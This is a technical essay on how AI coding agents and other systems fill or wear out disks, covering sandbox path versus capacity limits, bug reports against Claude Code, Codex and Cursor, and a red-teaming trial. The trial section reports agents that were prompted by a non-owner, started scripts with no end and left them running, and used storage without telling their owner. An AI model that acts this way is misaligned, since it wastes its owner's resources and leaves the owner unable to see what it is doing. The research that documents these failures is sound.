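The servers ran out of disk space, which the database shared with its own maintenance work. A separate partition for the operating system might have kept the servers running, but it probably would not have kept the plants open, because they needed the database and it would still have been full. Toyota's statement doesn't identify what filled the disk. If it was something unrelated, such as a program's logs, moving those files to their own partition could have prevented the halt.

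More free space, a check of the free space before the maintenance began, or a backup that could not fail for the same reason would have been more useful. The statement doesn't explain "the same system", which may mean that the two copies shared a disk or only that they were set up alike. If they were only set up alike, separate partitions would have helped little, because two copies of the same data, on partitions of the same size and undergoing the same maintenance, would run out of space together. Ganesan and colleagues left out this kind of failure by giving only one node a fault at a time.

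### The Spirit rover

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004 and stopped communicating normally on 21 January. It had run out of working memory (RAM), though people often remember the fault as a full flash memory, the storage that keeps its contents when the power is off. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, two of the engineers who worked on the rover, explains the fault in detail.

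Spirit's software already used seven separate filesystems, each with its own size, including 224 MB of flash for scientific and engineering data and two small areas in RAM for temporary files. To work faster, the commercial software library that managed the files kept a description of every directory in RAM, including entries for deleted files. Deleting a file therefore freed space in flash but none in RAM. The amount of RAM the library needed depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held, and Spirit had been accumulating files since its launch.

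Two wrong settings made this much more serious. The library started with 256 KB of RAM and was supposed to have a limit, but the engineers had left it free to take more, 256 KB at a time, from the rover's general supply, which was normally a little over 4 MB. When that supply ran out, the file operation should have failed with an error, but the second wrong setting made the system suspend the task that had made the request, without reporting anything.

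A health monitor on the rover detected the suspended task and restarted the computer, as designed. On starting up, the software read the directories in flash again, rebuilt the same description and used up the same memory. The next attempt to create a file caused another restart. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*, Spirit restarted more than 130 times before its operators regained control.

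The separate filesystems didn't contain the failure, because they all relied on one library. The suspended task still held a lock that other tasks needed to use any files, so the rover could not send its recorded data. The shutdown procedure waited for the same lock, so the rover also could not shut down for the night and eventually drained its batteries.

The engineers recovered the rover by commanding it to start with an empty filesystem in RAM instead of the one in flash. They then released the memory by deleting old files together with their directories. Later they erased the flash and rebuilt its filesystem. Spirit resumed normal scientific work fifteen Martian days after the failure began.

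Another partition would not have prevented the failure, because none of the filesystems had run out of space. Reeves and Neilson write that a fixed limit on the library's memory would have prevented it by keeping the library from consuming the rover's free memory. Such a limit applies the idea of a partition to RAM. The failure also supports the prediction that a storage boundary does not limit the use of resources that are off the disk.

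Even so, the engineers decided not to add the limit while the rover was on Mars. They didn't know how the software would behave when the library reached the limit, and testing every case would have delayed an update with other improvements. When growth reaches a limit of any kind, some program has to handle the resulting error, and the database experiments show how badly programs can do this.

They chose to make the library's description smaller and the rover better at recovering. The new software cleared out the entries for deleted files at each start and switched to the empty filesystem automatically after repeated restarts. It also no longer waited indefinitely for the lock when shutting down. The operators began to watch the rover's free memory and adopted a rule to stop all scientific and engineering activities if it fell to 800 KB. Measurements from a rehearsal before the landing had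 already shown the free memory shrinking, but the team was short of time and nobody analysed them.

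## How much disk space agent sandboxes allow

Developers usually confine agents with a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts what a program can reach or use. A sandbox may have a path limit, which controls which files and directories a program can write to. It may also have a capacity limit, which caps how much the program can store and is the only one of the two that stops an agent from filling a disk.

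### Path limits on a programmer's own machine

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but it is off by default. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any other directories the user adds. The filesystem settings Anthropic describes list paths to allow or deny and don't include a limit on disk space.

In the earlier example, Cargo downloaded an image library into a cache in Ana's home directory. With the sandbox on, that download would fail because the cache is outside the project. Ana could fix this by adding the cache to the allowed paths. But the cache and the project are both in /home, so a sandboxed build could still fill the partition that holds her documents and the agent's transcripts. The sandbox prevents commands from changing most of Claude Code's own folder, but the harness needs free space there to extend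 a transcript.

Some writes bypass the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in editing tools follow separate permission rules, and commands the user has set to run automatically have the user's full access. Docker, a program that runs containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing the necessary Docker commands as exceptions. On Linux, a background service that normally runs as root stores Docker's images and containers under /var. An agent whose other commands can write only to a project in /home could therefore fill /var by building large images. This kind of service was a stated exception to the first prediction, that the system outside the agent's storage survives.

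Claude Code can also run commands without a sandbox when the user expects one. It does this by default if a required program is missing, although an administrator can make it exit instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may also request to rerun it outside.

Codex's filesystem settings don't limit how many bytes or files an agent can write. Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in its default mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes: read-only, edits within the project, and unrestricted. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a more detailed system, still in beta, that sets each path to `read`, `write` or `deny`. Permission to write includes permission to delete. The built-in profile for ordinary work allows writing in the project and the system's temporary directories. The only numeric filesystem setting controls how many levels of folders Codex searches for files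 that match a `deny` pattern.

### How Bubblewrap and Landlock restrict writing

On Linux, both products use Bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the directory tree. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, shows the main options that Codex passes to it:

`bwrap --ro-bind / / --bind $CWD $CWD`

The first option makes the whole directory tree read-only. The second places a writable current working directory on top of it with a bind mount, which makes an existing directory appear at a chosen place in the tree. This resembles mounting a partition at /home, but it adds no filesystem and no free space. New files take blocks from the same filesystem they would use without the sandbox. If 400 GB are free there, a sandboxed program can use all of it.

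A program can write to the permitted directories until the filesystem is full, and then it gets the usual full-disk error. Even a small write anywhere else can fail with the error "Read-only file system".

Codex can fall back on Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel that lets a program give up some of its own access rights. The program gives the kernel a list of directories and the rights to keep in each, such as reading, creating and deleting files. Every program it starts inherits the restrictions. The kernel checks these rights when a program opens or creates a file, but Landlock doesn't count how much the program then adds to it.

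On a Mac, both products use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system, to apply similar path rules. On Windows, Codex can run commands under a separate account with fewer privileges. This might make it easier to limit disk space, because Windows can set a disk quota for each account. An owner could then limit the space used by files that belong to the sandbox account without limiting their own.

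Some sandboxes limit resources other than disk space. *ai-jail 1.0.0*, a tool built on Bubblewrap and Landlock, allows 4,096 processes and 65,536 open files by default. It also turns off core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that Linux can save after a crash. This saves some disk space, but one process with one open file can still fill a disk. Linux can also limit the size of each file, but a program could get around this by writing many files.

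### A formal path rule

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained agents to work through a shell and gave a formal definition of their sandbox. For a process P and everything it starts, the sandbox guarantees four conditions, slightly simplified here:

- writes(P) ⊆ W
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(P) = ∅
- time(P) ≤ T

The process can write only inside the task's working directory, W, and read only from W and a fixed set of system paths, R. It cannot use the network, and a separate watchdog program kills it after time T.

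The condition on writing restricts only where an agent writes, so a file in W that fills the disk still satisfies it. The time limit T restricts the amount indirectly, because a process can write no more than the drive's speed multiplied by T. In the experiments, T was 10 seconds and an agent could take six steps per task. At 100 MB/s, that allows 1 GB per command and 6 GB per task, while a drive that writes 2 GB/s allows 120 GB per task.

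The tasks needed almost none of this disk space. The median task folder held 380.5 bytes in the standard set and 7.8 KB in the harder one, so even a limit of a few megabytes would have been generous. Short timeouts are impractical for most programming work, and a build allowed to run for ten minutes could write 60 GB at 100 MB/s. Killing the process then would stop the writing but leave the files on disk.

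A capacity limit would add a fifth condition:

size(W) ≤ B

Here B is a number of bytes. Landlock has no rule for such a limit, so the filesystem or another program that measures W would have to enforce it.

The permitted rights also include deleting anything in W, so Su and Wen added a filter that rejects commands matching known patterns for recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything inside it. A filter that checks only a command's text may miss the same deletion when a script performs it.

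### Disk sizes in hosted sandboxes

A hosted sandbox runs on the provider's computers. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes containers where Claude can run code while answering a request from a customer's software. Each has 5 GiB of workspace storage, 5 GiB of memory and one processor. The containers have no internet access, so a build cannot fill the disk by downloading packages. A command writing 100 MB/s could still fill the workspace in about 54 seconds.

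A full workspace can also cause trouble in later requests, because customers can reuse a container for up to 30 days. Anthropic saves the container when it is idle and restores it on request. A customer who doesn't need the old files can get an empty workspace by leaving the container's ID out of the next request.

Anthropic's list of error codes has one for commands that run too long and one for output that exceeds the maximum size, but none for a full disk. A command that runs out of disk space probably returns its own error message, like any other failed command. The model can read that message, but the customer's software would have to search the text to detect the problem.

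Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents in Anthropic's cloud, provides more space. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* gives a maximum of 10 GB of disk and 8 GB of memory, and each session gets its own fresh container, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. The reference doesn't specify what happens when the disk is full, or whether "up to 10 GB" means that Anthropic reserves 10 GB for every session or only limits each session to that amount. Either way, a build that peaks at 20 GB, as in the earlier example of fifty agents, would not fit.

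OpenAI offers hosted sandboxes in three sizes, from one virtual processor with 1 GB of memory to four with 16 GB. The description of these sizes refers customers to separate documentation for limits on files. It doesn't mention disk space, but OpenAI may well enforce a disk limit.

OpenAI says its code interpreter containers come with 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB of memory and expire after 20 minutes without use. These figures don't show how much a program can write to disk. OpenAI describes the hosted shell's storage as "ephemeral block storage" and deletes the data when the container expires. Block storage normally comes in devices of a set size, so disk space is probably limited, but many containers might share the same limit. Commands in the hosted shell cannot use `sudo`, so an agent can't use it to reach space reserved for root.

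Docker rents out cloud sandboxes for agents, with 1 to 16 processors and 2 to 32 GiB of memory. Its table of sizes doesn't list disk space.

### What happens at the limit

Two sandboxes with the same 10 GB limit can fail in different ways, depending on how the provider enforces it.

A **fixed-size virtual disk** is a file or a region of storage that looks like a complete disk to the system inside the sandbox, much like IBM's minidisks. It works like a fixed partition if the provider sets the space aside in advance. If it takes space from the host only as it fills, the host can run out of space before the virtual disk is full, as with a thin volume.

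A **project quota** limits a directory tree regardless of which user owns the files in it, so an agent running under Ana's account doesn't use up Ana's own quota. At the limit, XFS returns the usual full-disk error, while ext4 returns "disk quota exceeded". The ext4 message is more helpful to a model because it shows that the agent has used up its own allowance. Like other quotas, a project quota reserves no space.

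A tmpfs is a temporary filesystem that Linux keeps in memory. By default it can grow to half of the machine's RAM, but an administrator can set a smaller size, and Bubblewrap has an option for this. A program that reaches the limit gets a full-disk error. The files also count as memory, so a sandbox with 4 GB of RAM and a 4 GB tmpfs would probably run out of memory before the tmpfs filled up. The kernel might then kill one of the sandbox's processes. Everything in a tmpfs disappears when the system unmounts the filesystem, so it suits scratch files but not the only copy of a project.

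Docker's writable layer holds the changes a container makes to its read-only image. Unless an operator sets a limit, this layer can use all the free space on the filesystem where Docker keeps its data. With the overlay2 storage driver, Docker can enforce a limit only if that filesystem is XFS with project quotas turned on. The limit also doesn't cover host directories that the user has mounted in the container. A coding agent's project is often in such a directory, so a 10 GB limit on the writable layer might not restrict the build output.

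The writable layer also makes cleaning up harder. If an agent deletes software that came with the image when the disk is full, it frees no space, because Docker only hides files in the read-only image. Changing one byte of a large file from the image can use a lot of space, since overlay2 first copies the whole file into the writable layer.

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers, groups containers into pods. Operators can limit the temporary storage that a pod uses, including its writable layers and logs. A program on each server measures this usage at intervals. If a pod is over its limit, Kubernetes evicts it, stopping its containers and discarding their temporary files.

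The write that crosses the limit still succeeds, so the model gets no full-disk error and has no chance to delete its build output and continue. If measurements were ten seconds apart, a program writing 100 MB/s could exceed the limit by 1 GB before Kubernetes detected it. On a nearly full server, that might affect other pods. Eviction frees the space without relying on the model to delete the right files. But if the harness is in the same pod, it stops too, and its transcript may be lost unless the operator stores it elsewhere. Kubernetes may then start a replacement, which could repeat the task and exceed the limit again, much as Spirit kept restarting into the same fault.

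### Which products limit capacity

| System | Where commands may write | Storage limit | At the limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Working directory, temporary directory, added directories | Settings described cover paths only | Behaviour on a full disk not described | Anthropic |
| Codex, workspace profile | Project folders and temporary directories | No size setting | Behaviour on a full disk not described | OpenAI |
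| Research sandbox for shell agents | One directory per task | No limit on bytes in the specification; 10 seconds per command | Watchdog kills the command when time runs out | Su and Wen |
| Anthropic's code execution tool | Workspace directory | 5 GiB | No error code for a full disk | Anthropic |
| Claude Managed Agents | A separate container for each session | Up to 10 GB | Not stated | Anthropic |
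| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes | A separate workspace for each session | Disk size not stated with the container sizes | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Docker's cloud sandboxes | A separate cloud sandbox | Table of sizes covers processors and memory only | Not stated in the table of sizes | Docker |

Anthropic's two hosted products come closest to a partition, because both have a documented maximum size. It is unclear whether they also guarantee that much space. The documented controls for Claude Code and Codex restrict which paths the agent can write to. They don't reduce the risk that the agent fills the disk by writing to a permitted directory. Other local agents, such as Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode, may handle this differently.

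OpenAI's and Docker's hosted sandboxes can't be placed in either group unless their disk sizes are known. Even a hosted sandbox with no disk limit would keep a runaway write off the customer's laptop, because the files are on the provider's disks. The provider needs the limit to protect its other customers.

A programmer who works locally can combine a path limit with a partition. In Codex, for example, the programmer could keep the project on its own partition and, as one of OpenAI's sample profiles does, deny access to the system's temporary directories. The path limit would keep sandboxed commands from writing to other partitions, and the partition would cap how much they could store. Tools that need temporary files would have to use a folder inside the project. Codex would still save its own records in the home directory unless the programmer moved them.

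## Bug reports of coding agents filling and wearing out disks

In 2026, users of coding agents published measurements of full and heavily worn disks on forums and public issue trackers, where developers collect bug reports. The table shows four cases from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Product and machine | What it wrote | Where | Amount | Capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
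| Claude Code on a Mac | Output of helper agents | `/private/tmp/claude-501` | 537 GB in one session | None below the whole 2 TB disk |
| Cursor in two containers on a Mac | Build caches | `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` in each container | Containers of 1.08 TB and 160 GB, nearly all caches | None below the whole 2 TB disk |
| Cursor on Ubuntu Linux | Build caches | `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` | 2.9 GB | A 3.6 GB tmpfs |
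| Codex | Diagnostic log | `~/.codex/logs_2.sqlite` | About 37 TB in 21 days | Irrelevant, because the file barely grew |

### Helper agents' output in Claude Code

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a helper agent, whose output it saves in a file under /tmp. On 19 February 2026, a user reported in issue 26911 on Claude Code's GitHub page that these files had grown to 537 GB in one research-heavy session and filled a Mac's 2 TB disk. The user said the disk had filled at least six times in 30 days. According to the user, the files grew large when helpers fetched web pages or searched through code, and Claude Code never deleted them, even after the session ended.

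The model can't have composed 537 GB of text, which would take more than 40 years at 100 tokens (roughly 400 bytes) a second. Nearly all of it must have come from elsewhere, such as copied tool output, though the user didn't establish exactly what the files contained.

On a Mac, /tmp is an ordinary directory on the data volume, which shares its free space with the system, so the case fits the prediction that a separate directory doesn't stop a disk from filling. The user didn't say which programs failed. Another Claude Code user, who ran many sessions at once, found 107 GB in the same kind of folder after a few days and reported that other tools failed until someone cleaned up. This fits the prediction that whatever shares the filled space fails.

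A separate partition for /tmp would have stopped the files earlier and left room for the user's documents. It would not have helped Joris (2026), who described a similar problem in *Claude Desktop*. Joris's home folder took up 730 GB, but its visible folders held only 140 GB. Joris traced most of the difference to 472 GB of debugging data in the hidden folder `~/.claude/debug`, which took about 20 minutes to delete. To confine a harness to one partition, an owner has to know every place where it writes.

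Anthropic has since changed Claude Code so that, from 17 March 2026, it kills a background shell task if its output exceeds 5 GB, to keep runaway processes from filling the disk. The harness enforces this capacity limit itself, but the limit applies to shell tasks, and the GitHub report was about helper agents. It also counts each task separately, so even if it covered helpers, 108 of them could each write just under 5 GB and together produce the same 537 GB.

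Eight days later, Anthropic fixed a bug that had kept the harness from ever deleting saved tool results, whatever retention period the user had chosen. Regular deletion helps against slow accumulation, but with a retention period of 30 days it does little about a session that fills the disk in a day. In July, Anthropic also limited Claude Code to 20 helpers at a time by default and stopped helpers from starting other helpers unless the user allows it. Fewer helpers writing at once should fill a disk more slowly, but their finished output can still add up.

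### One Cursor cache with and without a limit

Cursor runs its agent's commands in a sandbox. To let builds run there, it redirects the caches of Cargo and similar tools to its own temporary folder, but it didn't clean up the folder afterwards.

Trevor Campbell worked on two projects in development containers, which package a project's tools so that they don't have to be installed on the computer itself. In Campbell's *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB* (2026), the larger container held 264 cache folders. Cargo's build output was in 218 of them, so Cursor had apparently kept a new copy of much the same compiled code for one session after another. The caches were in the containers' writable layers and survived every restart. The Mac's 2 TB disk had about 210 GiB free when Campbell found them and about 1.2 TiB free after the clean-up.

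The containers kept the agent's files apart from the Mac's, but both used the same free space. Of the four cases, this one most clearly supports the prediction that a boundary without reserved capacity doesn't prevent a disk from filling. The disk never became completely full, so we can't tell from this case which programs would have failed if it had. Campbell wrote that the Mac had become difficult to use, while Cursor kept working.

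The larger cache had grown by an average of about 9 GB a day over roughly four months. A weekly check of free space would have caught this in time, but would be too slow for the command in the earlier example, which writes 100 MB every second. The cause was harder to find because the project folders were on the Mac and the containers reached them through bind mounts, so the projects looked a normal size and cleaning them freed little space. Campbell warned that other users might delete whole containers to get the space back, and lose other data along with the caches.

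The same cache behaved differently on an Ubuntu machine where /tmp was a 3.6 GB tmpfs. *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache* reports that commands began to fail with the error "Disk quota exceeded" because the shell could no longer create temporary files in /tmp, even though the root filesystem still had 388 GB free. Deleting the cache reduced /tmp usage from 80% to 1%, and the errors stopped.

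The error is odd, because /tmp still had 734 MB and 87% of its inodes free. A tmpfs that has reached its size limit normally returns "no space left on device" instead. A quota of 80% for each user would explain both the message and the figure:

0.8 × 3.6 GB = 2.88 GB

Linux can enforce user quotas on a tmpfs, but nobody in the discussion checked whether this machine had one. If it did, Cursor had used up the user's quota, while root and other accounts could still have used the remaining 734 MB.

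The limit on /tmp protected the disk, but the cache took up memory. If the tmpfs had its default size of half the machine's RAM, the machine had about 7 GB of RAM, and the cache could have occupied 40% of it. The user had also seen an error that means the shell can't start another process. A Cursor employee replied that the error might have a separate cause.

In a later reply, one person reported an 891 GB Cursor cache on a Mac whose 2 TB drive was almost full. The 3.6 GB tmpfs at /tmp on the Ubuntu machine prevented the cache from growing that large there. It would also have stopped a legitimate Cargo build, described in another reply, that put 40 GB in the cache.

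Cursor's staff confirmed in both discussions that the missing clean-up was a bug. They advised Campbell to delete old caches on a schedule, or to move the folder to a dedicated Docker volume or a tmpfs. A Docker volume makes the growth easier to see, but it has no size limit by default, so the cache could still fill the Mac's disk. The Ubuntu user was running version 3.16.17, a much later release than Campbell's 3.7.21, and Cursor still had no date for a fix.

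### A log that wears out the drive without growing

Codex keeps a diagnostic log in a small SQLite database. Rui Fan, a developer who posts on GitHub as 1996fanrui, reported in *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year* (2026) that Codex was writing to this database continuously. Fan's main SSD had absorbed about 37 TB in 21 days. The yearly figure in the title follows from that measurement:

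- 37 TB ÷ 21 days ≈ 1.76 TB a day
- 1.76 TB × 365 days ≈ 643 TB a year
- 37 TB ÷ 1,814,400 seconds ≈ 20.4 MB/s

Notebookcheck, a site that reviews computer hardware, compared this with the endurance rating of a typical 1 TB consumer drive, about 600 TB of writes. At Fan's rate, a new drive would reach that rating in 341 days. The manufacturer's warranty ends at that point, but many drives last longer. The 37 TB is also a total for the whole drive, so other programs must have written some of it.

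*Beyond Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the cause was Codex always logging at TRACE, the most detailed level, and ignoring the setting that should have reduced the detail. In a 15-second window, it inserted 36,211 rows into its log and deleted as many. The log file stayed about the same size because SQLite reuses the space left by deleted rows.

SQLite wrote much more data for each row than the row itself contained. It stores data in pages, usually of 4 KB, and changing one row means writing the whole page. In the mode that Codex used, SQLite first adds the changed page to a second file, the write-ahead log, and later copies it into the database. If logging accounted for all 20.4 MB/s, each row caused about 8 KB of writing, or two pages.

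No size limit can detect this, because the log freed space as fast as it used more. If Fan had moved the log to a 1 GB partition, Codex could have written the equivalent of the whole partition every 49 seconds without ever filling it.

The five predictions don't cover disk wear. One of them is that a storage boundary doesn't limit resources that are off the disk. But write endurance belongs to the disk itself, and a capacity limit still doesn't protect it.

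The drive records how much data has been written to it, and its owner can check the total. In a guide to the bug, Vaughan (2026) points to the drive's Data Units Written field, where each unit is 512,000 bytes. A reading of 51,513,788 units, for example, means that 26.38 TB has been written to the drive since it was new. Vaughan also suggests comparing the number of rows in the log with the highest row number. If the highest row number is far larger, Codex has been adding and deleting rows rapidly.

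The same logging filled at least one user's disk. In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, the user described a script they had written to clear the write-ahead file. The script also had to stop Codex, because the operating system doesn't free a deleted file's blocks while a program still has the file open. SQLite normally reuses the write-ahead file from the beginning, but the file can keep growing if another process is still reading older data. The user didn't say whether this was the cause. A separate partition would have kept the file from filling the rest of the disk, but it wouldn't have prevented the wear.

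Classmethod's *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* (2026) suggested that Linux and macOS users replace the log with a link to a file in /tmp, so that the writes go to memory. The log contains no conversations, so losing it at a restart does no harm. But the workaround reduces writes to the drive only if /tmp is a tmpfs, which is held in memory. On a Mac, /tmp is on the SSD, so the link would only move the writes to another folder on the same drive.

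OpenAI closed Fan's report on 22 June 2026, when it released version 0.142.0 with two fixes. Fan measured about 85% less logging afterwards. If total writes to the drive fell by the same share, they would be about 96 TB a year, and a drive rated for 600 TB would take a little over six years to reach that limit. According to OpenAI's release notes, version 0.143.0 in July stopped Codex from saving another class of log events and removed a full-text record of its network messages.

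IT之家's *Mac用户称OpenAI Codex导致电脑卡顿，关闭应用后也无法恢复* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a MacBook Air that was still writing about 207 MB a minute while Codex was mostly idle. That is 109 TB a year, about a sixth of Fan's rate. The owner posted the figure two days after OpenAI closed the original report but before the July release, so it doesn't show whether the later changes solved the problem. The drive in such a laptop is soldered in place, so the owner can't replace it when it wears out.

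Vaughan argues that agents need budgets for disk use as well as for tokens, the units of text that a model processes. As of version 0.142.2, Codex had built-in controls only for tokens. A cap on the daily total would catch this fault better than a cap on write speed, because many ordinary builds write faster than the fault's 20 MB/s. A budget of 50 GB a day would have triggered an alarm on Fan's machine after about 41 minutes.

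### Transcripts lost to a full disk

If a harness shares a disk with its agent and the disk fills up, the harness will probably be unable to add to its transcript. Until July 2026, Claude Code gave no warning when this happened. In the notes for version 2.1.217, Anthropic announced a warning for when the harness can't write the transcript, for example because the disk is full, "instead of losing transcripts silently".

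Claude Code's old behaviour amounts to one of the two responses to a full audit log, letting the agent continue without a record. A harness can hold the current conversation in memory, so the session might look normal to the user. The user would notice the loss only when they tried to resume the session or wanted to know which command had deleted a file. Anthropic's note describes the fault in general terms and gives no example of a lost session, so it is evidence that this could happen, but not of how often it did.

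The new warning helps a person watching the screen more than it helps an agent running overnight, and the note doesn't mention stopping the session. On an ordinary Mac, the 537 GB of helper output and the transcripts in `~/.claude` share the same free space, so the harness's temporary files can leave no room for its records. The owner could prevent the loss in most cases by moving the harness's folder to its own partition.

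### Who wrote the data

In the four cases in the table, the harness determined where the files went and whether anything deleted them. It saved the helpers' output, redirected the build caches and kept the diagnostic log. The models' choices also mattered, because their commands started the builds and helpers, but no user described a model deliberately creating an enormous file.

In *Codex Desktop continuously generates Crashpad pending dumps, growing without any limit*, Jolg42 reports that the desktop version of Codex kept adding crash reports to a folder, which reached 4.9 GB and 54,504 files in one day. At that rate, the reports would fill the 20 GB ext4 filesystem from the earlier example in about four days, long before they used up its inodes.

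The agent's own commands contributed more in a case described by another participant in the OpenAI forum discussion. Codex was testing a system of five Docker containers and rebuilt it for every test run, which left about half a terabyte in Docker's build cache. A model could avoid some of that by rebuilding less often, although Docker, not the agent, kept the cached data.

Path limits apply mainly to the commands that a model runs, but a filesystem's capacity limit can also contain a faulty harness if the harness keeps its files on that filesystem.

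### What bug reports can't measure

People write bug reports when something has gone badly wrong, so these cases are weak evidence about a typical machine. Classmethod's writer found 2.8 MB of debug logs on a computer with Claude Code, while Joris had about 170,000 times as much. The amount written to disk also varied widely among Codex users. *OpenAI Codex桌面端被曝月消耗150GB流量和5TB硬盘写入量* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, cites a Mac user whose SSD received 4.8 TB of writes in a month with the desktop app. Fan's drive received about eleven times as much per day. At the lower rate, a drive rated for 600 TB of writes would last more than ten years.

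Each report also describes one person's computer, projects, software versions and habits. Nobody ran the same work on a second machine without the agent, so it is hard to say how much of the 4.8 TB came from Codex and how much from ordinary programming. The evidence is strongest where the developers confirmed the fault, as Cursor's staff did, or where a change in the software reduced disk writes, as in Fan's test.

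To estimate a rate, one would need to know how many people used each version, for how long, and on what kind of disk. The reports give only the number who complained. That number could be both unrepresentative and too low, because a worn drive shows no symptoms for years and Campbell's caches grew for months before anyone found them. In June 2026, Classmethod's list of coding tools had no reports of excessive writing by Cursor, but Campbell found more than a terabyte of Cursor's caches that same month.

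## Live trials and measurements of agents that use up resources

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate search for faults, unlike bug reports, which come from people who stumble on them. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to a shell, stored notes, a scheduler and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with a 20 GB volume. People could reach the agents by email or on Discord, a chat service. All the agents had unrestricted shells, and some could use `sudo`.

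### Four attempts to start a loop

A false alarm led to one test. Two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be answering each other endlessly, so their owner shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to start a real loop, with all the requests coming from someone who didn't own the agents.

In the first attempt, this person asked Ash to keep looking for recently modified files until nothing changed. Ash found one, waited about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped.

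The next request had no natural end. Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and watch the same file to see whether it went stale, so every check changed the file again. Ash started two shell scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the set-up was complete. When the person asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and scripts that would be hard to kill, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

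In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux on Discord to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It worked out the mistake and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

Finally, the person told each agent to reply to whatever the other posted and to add a question. The agents designed a protocol for working together, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. In the first version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In their later web version, they wrote that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. The two scripts are therefore better evidence of open-ended use than the relay, because a script keeps running without further decisions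 by the model.

None of these loops would have filled a 20 GB volume quickly. At 4 bytes per token, 60,000 tokens are about 240 KB of text. A script that added a 100-byte line to a log every second would write 8.6 MB a day and take more than six years to fill the volume.

The loops mainly used processor time on the owner's server and calls to a paid model. This fits the prediction that a storage boundary doesn't limit the use of other resources, although the amounts were small. At $10 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens would cost 60 cents. The bill would be higher if that count leaves out the conversation history, which the model processes again on every turn.

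### Ten emails with attachments

In another test, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations. Each agent created a file about the researcher and added to it after every exchange. The agents' owner monitored the server and saw its storage use rise each time, but the agents never mentioned that they were using more space.

The researcher then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the owner confirmed that the email server had stopped serving. The test ended there because it relied on email.

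Email encoding makes attachments about a third larger, so ten 10 MB attachments come to roughly 133 MB. Even if the machine had stored ten copies of everything, they would have taken up less than 7% of the 20 GB volume. The failure therefore probably came from a limit other than the volume's size. This is an inference, because Shapira and colleagues don't identify the limit or say how much of the volume was free beforehand.

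The agents' accounts were with ProtonMail, an outside provider, so the cause may have been a mailbox quota or a restriction on incoming mail. Or the program that handled the messages may have run out of memory. In any of these cases, a larger disk volume would not have helped.

### Limits of the trial

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. Under OpenClaw's security recommendations, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to them on services such as Discord. The researchers ignored these recommendations and removed the default restrictions on tools. An owner who followed the recommendations would face fewer hostile requests, but could still ask for a monitoring script and get one that never stops.

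The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless someone told them to. The scheduler was also unreliable until an upgrade on 10 February, two days after the relay, so the trial may understate how long such jobs can run. Nobody tried to fill a volume, so the trial doesn't test whether separate storage protects the rest of a machine.

### How a small loop can leave large files

A loop that produces little text can still fill a disk if the harness saves the same text repeatedly. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured what eight frameworks for building agent harnesses left on disk. They ran each framework in a fresh sandbox, with the same tasks, model and tools, and compared the files before and after.

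In one task, the agent read the same 2 KB status file again and again. After 200 rounds, it could leave 323 MB behind. The worst frameworks saved the entire conversation at every step. If each round adds s bytes to the conversation, the total saved after T rounds is

s + 2s + … + Ts = s × T(T + 1) ÷ 2

With s = 2 KB and T = 200, that is about 40 MB. The measured figure is eight times larger, probably because each round also adds the model's own messages and some frameworks store the same text in several places.

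If storage keeps growing with the square of the number of rounds, such a loop would fill a 20 GB volume after about 1,600 rounds. An agent that checked the file once a minute would fill the volume in a little over a day. OpenClaw was not among the eight frameworks, so this calculation can't be applied to the job that Flux scheduled.

In frameworks that kept only a limited window of the conversation, the saved files grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Yu and colleagues also showed that storing repeated data only once made the saved files 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and they could still restore everything they checked.

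The researchers also measured a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes. The median task left 715 KB on disk, but a tenth of tasks left at least 81 MB, over a hundred times as much. One task left 131 MB, although the files it delivered totaled only 2.6 MB.

These measurements cover only what remained after a run. They exclude the peak during the run and package caches that several tasks share. A coding agent that downloads libraries and compiles programs could need much more space.

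### Memory peaks and the size of a volume

Another research team recorded the memory and processor use of coding agents on 144 software engineering tasks, using two models. Memory use peaked at up to 15.4 times its average, and the spikes came from the commands the agents ran. Retry loops appeared in 85% to 97% of tasks, and memory use built up as the loops continued.

Past runs were a poor guide to future ones. The time taken by the same task varied by a factor of 1.8 between runs, and the amount of text the model produced barely correlated with peak memory (r = −0.14).

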